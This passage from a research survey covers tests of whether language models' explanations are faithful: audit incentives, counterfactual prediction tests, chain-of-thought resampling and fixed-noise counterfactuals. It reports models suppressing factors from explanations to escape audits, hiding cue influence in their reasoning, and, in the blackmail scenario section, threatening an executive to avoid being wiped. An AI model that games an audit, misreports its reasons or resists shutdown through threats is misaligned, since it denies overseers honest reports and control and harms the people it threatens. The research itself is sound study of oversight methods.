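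Their conclusion is stronger than the first two problems justify. Matton and colleagues already sample 50 responses per question, and a paraphrase baseline can measure sensitivity to wording. The dependence between parts of the input is harder to fix. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people act, but they accept that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe, so their proposal still needs a test of faithfulness.

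### How audits change what models report

Checking every stated reason takes many runs, so an auditor may check only some of them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking only the factors listed as important in a model's explanation rewards the model for leaving factors out of the explanation.

In their set-up, a model reports a number pⱼ between 0 and 1 for the influence of each factor j. The true influence, Δⱼ, is the probability that replacing the factor changes the answer. The auditor estimates it from n replacements and deducts the squared difference between the report and the estimate. The expected deduction for a factor that the auditor checks is

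(pⱼ − Δⱼ)² + Δⱼ(1 − Δⱼ)/n

The second term comes from random error in the estimate, and even an honest report incurs it. Suppose a factor has a true influence of 0.5 and the auditor tries three replacements. If the auditor checks the factor, the penalty is 0.25/3, or about 0.08, for an honest report and 0.33 for a report of zero. But under this plan the auditor never checks factors reported as zero, so the model receives no penalty for the omission. Giving the model a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks creates the opposite problem, because the model then gains by naming factors that had no effect.

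If the chance of checking a factor doesn't depend on the report, honest reporting has the best expected score. Zhang and colleagues found that a compromise can also work: the auditor spreads a small part of the budget evenly over all factors and spends the rest on those reported as important. They simulated an agent that always chose the report with the best expected score. When the auditor allocated the whole budget according to the reports, the agent suppressed 37 per cent of factors. When the auditor spread 10 per cent of the budget evenly, about 98 per cent of the agent's reports were truthful.

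That share may be too small for a model with random outputs. If all factors have the same influence Δ, honest reporting does better than reporting nothing only when the evenly spread share exceeds c/(Δ² + c), where c is Δ(1 − Δ)/n. With n = 3 replacements, this threshold is 4 per cent for an influence of 0.9 but 25 per cent for an influence of 0.5. Ten replacements lower the second figure to 9 per cent. The experiments used temperature 0, which makes intermediate influences less common than in ordinary use.

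Five commercial models, including Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, responded to the same incentives when the prompt listed the expected payoff of each possible report. They nearly always suppressed factors when checks followed the reports and told the truth when checks didn't. The models adapted much less when the prompt described only the audit rule. This is weak evidence that current models work out how to avoid an audit on their own. But training a model on such scores rewards whichever reports score best, so the model could learn to suppress factors without ever reasoning about the audit.

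## Testing whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets a reader predict a model's output on related, altered inputs. For example, if a bank's model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's debt as the reason, a reader should be able to guess what it would decide if the debt were smaller. Unlike a self-generated counterfactual, the explanation doesn't have to propose an edit. The tester chooses the altered inputs, collects the reader's predictions and runs the model to check them.

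### The first tests

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced this test for explanations written in ordinary prose. In their example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. The explanation was factually correct but led readers to predict the wrong answer.

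For each explanation, language models wrote six to ten related questions. Readers inferred how the model being explained would answer each one, or marked the question as unanswerable from the explanation. Chen and colleagues call the share of inferred answers that match the model's real answers the precision of the explanation. If readers can infer answers to five questions and four match, the precision is 0.8. A second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions that readers could answer, so it is higher when an explanation applies to more varied questions.

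On yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, the average precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make the model easier to predict. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) similarly reports that, in question answering, making an explanation more fluent did not necessarily help a predictor.

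The readers agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 agreed with them almost as well, at 0.49, and later studies mostly use language models as the readers.

Precision doesn't show how well readers would have done without the explanation, so Hong and Roth (2026) collected predictions both with and without it in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* People and model judges both predicted better with the explanation. The average gain was about 31 percentage points for a weaker judge model and 15 for a stronger one, which was better at predicting without explanations. The judges could decide that an answer was impossible to infer, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often when they had an explanation. On one type of question, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was 41 per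 cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions.

### Normalised gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), applies the comparison to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In one task, the model under test reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second language model is given the description, the decision and a description of a slightly different patient. It predicts the first model's decision about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

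The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33. The same increase of 0.10 would give a gain of about 0.67 if accuracy started at 0.85. A gain of 1 means the predictor makes no mistakes once it has the explanation, and a negative gain means the explanation made the predictions worse.

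The test used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six are tables on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and staff turnover, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues turned into short descriptions. Paired cases from these tables differ in at most two features. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The researchers averaged the results over five predictors.

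### Counterfactuals from real records

They looked up the altered cases in existing data because a language model's edits can produce impossible cases. When they tried Matton and colleagues' method of changing one concept at a time, it turned a cancer patient in her sixties into one in her thirties but kept the statement that she had reached menopause at 40 or later. Another edit promoted a junior employee to an executive position but kept the same very low salary. A model's answer to such a case is weak evidence of how it treats real patients or employees.

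They also object that freely written questions can test a model's factual knowledge instead of its explanation. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

The researchers found pairs by grouping numbers into ranges, such as age bands, and searching each table for similar rows. They also required the chosen rows to have a mix of outcomes. The staff records are synthetic and a program generated the dilemmas, so not all the cases are real.

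Changing two features at once tests whether an explanation covers their interaction, but it makes failures harder to interpret. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned more than $50,000 and mainly cited her occupation. It reversed the prediction for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise identical. The explanation misled the predictor because it mentioned neither race nor marital status, but we can't tell from this pair which of the two changes mattered.

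### Results for 18 models

Explanations improved the predictions for every model, with average normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
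| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The gain rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. A Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters had the highest score, 36.5 per cent.

The last column shows the share of explanations that Mayne, Kang and colleagues call highly misleading, which ranges from about 5 to 15 per cent. The name is a little strong, because the count includes any pair on which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. Some errors are also unavoidable because the model's answers are partly random. But a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach a gain of 78 per cent for the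 larger Qwen model in the table and 91 per cent for the Gemma model, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

One misleading explanation came from GPT-5.2. It had to choose between letting a car hit a barrier, which would kill the four men inside, and swerving into four women who were crossing on a red signal. It chose the barrier and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the men and women swapped places, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and reversed its choice in the same way. Each model answered each version only once, and the researchers selected the example, so showing that gender determined the choices would require repeated runs.

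Misleading explanations of income predictions were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same. They were more common when education or occupation changed. Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they weigh relevant facts and are not hiding a social bias. These results are averages, so they would not rule out a bias in a small share of cases.

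### Explanations by other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on how recently she had joined, while Claude's emphasized her low pay for someone of her age and education. In the altered case, she had a higher degree and had been with the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' answers right when given the model's own explanation, and wrong when given the other model's.

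Mayne, Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, though *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage in a later experiment. The advantage is also small compared with the total gain. The GPT-5 models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9 per cent, and other models' explanations gave 31.7 per cent. Across the five families, other models' explanations kept 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so most of it comes from reasoning that another capable model could supply after seeing the case and the answer.

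Some of the gain also comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change. When the model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a different one 17 to 39 per cent of the time without the explanation and 12 to 20 per cent with it. A reader who assumed that small changes to the input rarely alter the answer would avoid many of these errors without the explanation.

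### From tables to open-ended work

Results varied widely even among questions with two possible answers. The average gain was 43 per cent on the diabetes cases but only 6 per cent on the self-driving car dilemmas, where explanations from a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters gave a gain of −30 per cent. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also tried social bias questions that don't come from a table. They had a language model write the edits, which had to be possible. The gain was 9.4 per cent for one model and 2.9 per cent for another. These questions differ from the medical and business cases in both subject and source, so it is unclear whether explanations help less with free text or with questions about social groups.

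When the model writes a whole text, the test needs a new definition of a correct prediction. Suppose the explanation is that the model's summaries focus on named people and places. Many different summaries of a new article would fit that description, and a reader's guess is unlikely to match the model's wording. Chen and colleagues suggested showing readers the real output among fakes and asking them to pick it out. The fakes would have to lack named people and places, or the explanation wouldn't help readers choose.

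Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to news summaries and medical suggestions in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Explanations helped readers predict the summaries but left much more room for improvement on the medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that the test is better suited to tasks that depend on skill than to tasks that depend on knowledge. This fits the dollar bill example. Someone who knows how a model selects facts for a summary can apply that to a new article, but knowing why it suggested one treatment may reveal little about what it would suggest for another disease.

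In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers trained models to explain behaviour in real conversations, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effect of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong. The gains on tabular questions are therefore poor evidence that explanations help readers predict a chatbot or an agent.

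### Training models to support predictions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the test as a training signal. Their method repeats the following steps, after creating the pairs of questions, for up to six rounds:

1. They create pairs of questions. In one setting, the original question contains a planted cue, such as the user's own opinion, and the altered question leaves it out. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most.
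2. The model answers both questions and writes a chain of thought.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the original question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the altered question. It also makes a prediction without the reasoning.
4. If the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, for example to admit that the cue decided the answer. The copy has ten attempts to produce reasoning from which the simulator predicts correctly.
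5. Training makes the model more likely to write reasoning that supports correct predictions and less likely to write reasoning that leads to wrong ones.

Apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the quantity that the last step minimises is

−R · log p(good) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(bad))

Here p(good) is the probability the model gives to the helpful reasoning and its answer, and p(bad) is the probability it gives to the unhelpful reasoning and its answer. The weight R is larger when the reasoning determined whether the prediction was right. The formula does not penalise the model for following a cue, as long as this is stated in its reasoning.

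In one test case, someone asked whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband had been saving, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with her and didn't say that her opinion had influenced it. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, said it would adjust its response to match her view, and gave the same answer as before. A reader can now tell that the model would have answered differently if she hadn't given her opinion.

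For planted cues, Hase and Potts score the simulator as an overseer that has to detect whether the cue changed the answer:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of other answers cleared)

An overseer that detects 49 per cent of the influenced answers and clears 81 per cent of the others scores √(0.49 × 0.81) = 0.63, while one that never suspects a cue scores 0. Training raised the score for GPT-OSS-120B by 35 points on a standard set of exam questions and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On pairs of sentences, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Describing the test to a Qwen model in the prompt raised its score by 11 points, whereas training raised it by about 36.

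On the more general counterfactuals, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the simulator would have improved just as much without seeing the reasoning, because the model's answers had become more predictable. Accuracy on the exam questions didn't improve.

The 35-point and 2-point figures are on different scales, which exaggerates the contrast between them. If a cue changes 20 per cent of answers, detecting 87 per cent of those cases instead of 12 per cent raises accuracy by 15 points. A large gap remains even after allowing for this, and there was no transfer between the two kinds of training.

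Another experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They put the cue in the altered question instead of the original, so the model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. When it discussed the wrong cue, its reasoning didn't help the simulator. A model can learn to report one obvious influence when the cue is in its prompt, but nothing in the prompt shows which of a question's many features a general counterfactual will change, and an explanation covering all of them would be very long.

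The method also did poorly on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, training on cues that favour an answer raised the score from 34 to 72 per cent, but training on cues against an answer raised it only from 53 to 57 per cent. Cues against an answer still changed 18 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 22 per cent for cues in favour, so a lack of influence doesn't explain the weak result. The model also learned the training examples perfectly but didn't generalise to new questions. Hase and Potts suspect that negation is the problem. A model that learns to disclose one kind of influence may still leave out a closely related kind, so a developer can't assume that training on planted cues will make a lending model disclose its use of postcodes.

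### Prediction as a standard

Prediction tests avoid some problems of the tests in the previous section. An explanation that repeats the whole input can pass a test that looks for one inserted word, but it gives a predictor no new information. Prediction tests also still work if models stop following planted cues, because some changes to a case will always change a model's response.

However, the score depends on the reader. In the study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's prediction accuracy from 65 to 77 per cent, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79 to 84. The normalised gains also differ, at about 34 and 23 per cent. A low gain may therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that the reader could already work out most of its content. As predictors improve, the same explanation will tend to score lower.

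A predictor may also do well by solving the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that small text classifiers would give. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always chose the correct label would score 50 per cent. Yet given only a task description and the label names, predictors scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, which means they shared at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few predictions. In a test on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, predictors had the same average score with two different explanation methods, although one described the "dentist" label with words about teeth and dentistry and the other with words about scholarship and professors.

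Hiding the names of the labels forces predictors to use the explanations, but it creates another shortcut. The best explanation in that version revealed that "Class 0" meant "surgeon" but did not show how the classifier decides. Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation of this kind for comparison and using more cases that the classifier gets wrong.

A more basic objection is that an explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers correctly without describing how the model reaches them. Tests of faithfulness often rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues question this assumption, citing the randomness of models' outputs.

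A correct summary of a model's behaviour may be enough for someone who only needs to know what the model will do, but it is less useful for judging whether a decision was fair. Suppose a lending model relies on postcodes, and nearly all applicants from the postcodes it disfavours have large debts. The explanation "I refuse people with large debts" would predict almost every decision about real applicants. Taking counterfactuals from real records makes the false explanation harder to detect, because the records contain few people with large debts in favoured postcodes or small debts in disfavoured ones. To find out which factor the model uses, a tester has to change the postcode and keep the debt the same, even if the resulting applicant is unusual.

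## Changing the model's reasoning instead of its prompt

When a language model writes a chain of thought before deciding on a loan application, that text becomes part of the input to its answer. Researchers can therefore leave the application alone, change the reasoning and check whether the decision changes. This tests whether the written reasons affect the answer, which a prediction test can't show. The same test isn't possible on a credit scoring model, which produces nothing a person could read or change between the application and the decision.

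### Truncation and inserted mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chains of thought short after each sentence and asked it to answer immediately. If the answer is the same with and without the remaining sentences, those sentences probably didn't decide it. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30 per cent of people own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The original model had multiplied the two figures and correctly chosen 7.2 per cent. When the other model changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the original model calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67.

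The results varied widely between tasks. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time, and the model got 82 to 96 per cent of those questions right without any reasoning. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning.

Truncation takes little compute because the model writes only a short answer at each cut. But it can give misleading results for a sentence that starts a calculation, since the model has to answer before doing the calculation.

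### Resampling from one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish its reasoning. To measure the importance of a sentence S, they cut the reasoning just before S and have the model write on to a final answer 100 times. In some of these runs the model makes the same point again, so they keep only the runs whose new sentence differs in meaning, according to an automatic similarity score. They then compare the answers with those from 100 runs that keep S:

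importance(S) = Σ p′(a) · log[p′(a)/p(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of runs with S that end in answer a, and p′(a) is the same share for runs in which a different sentence replaces S. Matton and colleagues used the same divergence to measure the effect of a concept.

Suppose a model's reasoning about a loan includes the sentence "The applicant's debt is high." With this sentence in place, 80 per cent of runs refuse the loan. If 100 new runs start just before the sentence, 60 begin with a different point, and 18 of those 60 (30 per cent) refuse. The sentence's importance is 0.3 · log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. The other 40 runs mention the debt again, and 32 of them refuse. Including them would raise the refusal rate to 50 per cent and lower the importance to 0.22, although the sentence matters just as much.

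Chance differences also produce positive scores. For batches of 60 and 100 runs with two possible answers, a sentence with no effect would score above 0.05 about one time in 20. The chains of thought in this study averaged 144 sentences, so about seven sentences in each would pass that threshold by chance.

Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard maths problems. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence on the final answer. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately after a sentence, calculations seemed to matter most. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Its expected accuracy fell until the thirteenth sentence, which proposed converting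 the number to decimal. Accuracy then rose sharply, because the conversion leads to the correct answer of 19. Forcing an immediate answer at that sentence does not reveal its importance.

The method needs no access to the model's weights, but the researcher must be able to supply the start of the reasoning and let the model continue. It also takes a lot of computation. A chain of 144 sentences requires about 14,400 continuations. If each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, analysing a chain of about 4,200 tokens requires generating roughly 30 million tokens.

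A method that needs less computation stops the model from using one earlier sentence and measures the effect on later ones. It requires access to the model's internals, and its results correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with those from resampling. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that on two larger models, this method identified annotated links between reasoning steps no better than picking the most recent steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also masks parts of the reasoning, but measures the effect on the sentences the model actually wrote.

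*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) questions how special the influential sentences are. It compares continuing from a point in the reasoning with starting again, using the same total computation. Only 1 of 178 cases had a point from which continuing worked better than starting again. But this result concerns how to solve problems, not what led to a particular answer. The decision to convert to decimal can explain why one run reached 19 even if a new run would have been just as likely to reach it.

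For the same reason, an overseer (a person or model that checks another model) has to choose which outcome to measure. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance as how much it changes the chance of an outcome, either a correct answer or the model's original answer. In the loan example, the sentence about debt raises the chance of a refusal from 50 to 80 per cent, so its importance is 0.3. An overseer who wants to explain the refusal needs to measure the chance of the original answer, whether or not refusing was correct.

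### Stated self-preservation and blackmail

Lynch and colleagues (2025) published a scenario in which a model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair, and their reasoning may include statements such as "My primary goal is survival." In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such statements lead to the blackmail. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and resampled each sentence 100 times.

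Removing a sentence once may not remove its idea. The emails are still in the prompt, so the model can reach the same thought again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore search the new text for the closest match to the removed sentence and, if it is similar enough, resample again from there. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it takes before the idea stops recurring. Statements of self-preservation had the lowest resilience of any type, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

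A stricter measure of importance uses only runs in which the idea never returns. All types of sentence seemed about equally important under the original measure, but under the stricter one, plans mattered most and statements of self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. A change in the blackmail rate from 50 to 53 per cent would score about 0.002, and is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 runs. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements mostly justify the decision after the fact.

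The high score for plans is less informative. A run in which the model never plans blackmail will rarely end in blackmail, whatever replaced the original sentence, so selecting such runs makes plans look important. The low score for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, but it applies only to what the model writes. A model could act to avoid being wiped without writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the models seek to preserve themselves. Removing the planned shutdown from the emails would test the motive more directly. An overseer who deleted sentences about survival would probably do little to prevent the blackmail.

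### Handwritten edits and the model's own alternatives

An overseer might instead try to prevent blackmail by inserting a sentence that expresses doubt or raises an ethical concern. Macar and colleagues compared four sources for such sentences. They wrote some by hand, took some from other models, and some from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For the fourth source, they sampled many next sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

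The first three kinds had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail or whistleblowing. The model's own alternatives had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The table shows how often the reasoning continued as if the new sentence weren't there, including in a further test on maths problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
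| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Model's own alternative | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

One likely reason is that handwritten sentences often don't fit the context. In one run, the model wrote that only the executive's passcode could start the wipe. The researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model went on discussing his keycard. In another run, the model wrote that the executive's lover might have the passcode. The alternative "However, that's speculative" fitted that sentence, and the model turned to writing to the board instead.

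Models might also ignore edits to their reasoning because they notice the tampering, but Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that models have only a slight ability to detect such changes. The models detected changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own.

The models ignored handwritten sentences least often on maths problems. Macar and colleagues suggest this is because a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Lanham and colleagues also used a different model to write the mistakes they inserted, so similar tests on decisions about people could underestimate how much the reasoning matters.

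### Influences that the reasoning doesn't mention

Resampling can also show how a planted cue affects reasoning that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions along with a professor's suggestion of a wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the suggestion from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and had the model continue from there 100 times.

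The model gave the professor's answer more often as they kept more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. The suggestion apparently influenced many small choices about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30 per cent less often with the suggestion than without it. An overseer checking such reasoning for a false sentence may therefore not find one.

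Macar and colleagues ran a similar test on hiring decisions by a small Qwen model, using the candidate's name to suggest race and gender. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of eight CVs, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate their average effects. For one CV, sentences noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. Sentences that favoured an interview appeared somewhat more often for Black women than for white men (a correlation of 0.25), although models almost never mention race or gender when they reason about such decisions.

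Each effect is measured from the point just before the sentence, which makes some effects hard to interpret. Macar and colleagues report that describing a candidate as overqualified encouraged rejection. But the sentence "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the chance of an interview by about one point for four of the eight CVs. Earlier sentences about seniority may already have lowered that chance. With only one new run per sentence, this method can find patterns across many decisions but can't explain an individual decision.

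### What the model would have written on the same occasion

Resampling draws new random numbers on each run, so it shows what a model would tend to write after a change. Reusing the original random numbers with a different prompt shows what the model would have written on that particular occasion. Researchers call both results counterfactuals. The second resembles causal recourse, which changes a person's salary, for example, while keeping the unexplained factors specific to that person fixed.

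To answer the second question, one has to separate the model's probabilities from the randomness. The Gumbel method does this by giving each possible word w a random noise value u(w) and choosing the word with the highest total:

log p(w) + u(w)

Each noise value is −log(−log r), where r is a random number between 0 and 1. With noise of this form, the method chooses each word w with probability p(w).

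Suppose a model deciding on a loan can output one of three words. The table shows one set of noise values and what happens if the stated income is slightly or much higher.

| Word | Noise | Original probability | Total | Slightly higher income: probability | Total | Much higher income: probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.49 | 0.60 | −0.31 | 0.70 | −0.16 |
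| refuse | 1.1 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.29 | 0.20 | −0.51 |
| defer | 0.4 | 0.20 | −1.21 | 0.15 | −1.50 | 0.10 | −1.90 |

The original word is "refuse" because its noise value is high. The word is still "refuse", by a narrow margin, with the slightly higher income, but becomes "approve" with the much higher income. Another word can replace the original only if its probability has risen relative to the original's, so the counterfactual text tends to stay close to the model's original text.

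In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the random number generator's state as the model writes, so they can reproduce the noise later with almost no computing overhead. In one test, they had a model invent 114 people, then changed each person's sex while keeping the noise fixed. Incomes stayed the same or fell for most of the original men, and stayed the same or rose for most of the original women. The two original groups had the same median income, so an overseer who compared only the medians would have missed this.

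In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) start with a finished text when the random noise used to generate it was not saved. They draw noise values that would have led the model to choose each observed word, which requires the model's scores for every word in its vocabulary. They used this method to check edits to a model's weights, including one meant to teach GPT-2 XL only that the Louvre is in Rome. With the noise fixed, an unchanged model would reproduce its text exactly, so any difference comes from the edit. This edit and a similar one about koalas were the most precise of those tested, but they still altered unrelated sentences by about 10 to 15 per cent. An overseer could use the same check to look for side effects of a safety fix.

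The link to the original text weakens once the wording differs, because the saved noise applies to words in a new context. When Chatzi and colleagues changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in the first sentence of a story, the next sentences stayed almost the same, but Lyra's story ended in regret and Maeve's in a reunion with a lost love.

The answer also depends on how the software draws words. Another common method places the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks a random point. A point at 0.75 falls on "refuse" both for the original application and for the much higher income, whereas the noise in the table gives "approve". Both methods produce the same probabilities, so the model's outputs can't show which answer is right, and one has to know or assume which method the software uses.

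Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that simply running the model on the changed prompt is the right general approach. It works without access to the sampler, which outsiders lack for the most popular commercial models. Beckers also objects that the Gumbel method favours outputs close to the original, while a counterfactual explanation needs a different output. In the example, the much higher income leads to approval in 70 per cent of new runs. When the noise is inferred only from the original word "refuse", the Gumbel method gives "approve" just 35 per cent of the time. An applicant who applies again will get new random numbers, so 70 per cent is the relevant figure for recourse. Fixed noise is more useful for comparing two models or prompts, because it removes much of the random variation between them. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered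 noise to control how closely a rewritten student text resembles the original.

### Counterfactuals for an agent's actions

Keeping the noise fixed for each token can give absurd results when an agent picks from numbered options. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to confront the animal. The token-level method raises the probability of "2" because the agent chose that token before, so it predicts a higher chance that the agent confronts the lion.

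Pona and colleagues instead work with the meaning of the action. They classify the observed action, here as cautious, and infer the noise behind that category rather than behind the token. They use this noise to estimate how likely a cautious action would be in the new situation, then divide that probability among the available actions. Suppose the agent, when facing the lion, would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, and options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the inferred noise raises the chance of caution from 60 to 90 per cent, the probabilities become 60, 10 and 30 per cent.

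The method requires only running the model, not access to its internals, but it takes many samples to estimate how likely each category is. In one test, Pona and colleagues altered GPT-2 XL so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 4 per cent of cases with their method and in 40 per cent with the token-level one. However, the comparison favours their method because that method uses the original profession to generate the new text. All the models in their experiments were small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

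The prediction that a cautious agent would stay cautious is also partly an assumption. The software draws new random numbers for each action, so nothing in those draws makes an agent that happened to hide from a bear more likely to avoid a lion. The prediction also depends on how actions are classified. If shooting the lion from a tree were an option, it would count as cautious, but an overseer who classified actions by whether they harm the animal would group it with attacking. Seeing the agent hide from the bear would raise the predicted probability of shooting the lion under the first classification and lower it under the second.

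## Whether counterfactual evidence helps overseers

An overseer may suspect that a model's behaviour has an undisclosed or improper cause. For example, a hiring model might score applicants with certain names higher, or an assistant might help an employee bypass a safety check. If the model's reasoning doesn't mention the cause, the overseer can edit the prompt and see whether the behaviour stops.

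### Investigating odd behaviour with prompt edits

In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automate this work with a system called CHIVE, which has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question, which another model uses to measure the behaviour rate from then on.
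3. An investigator, also Opus, runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and compares the behaviour rates.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers keep those that score at least 8 out of 10.

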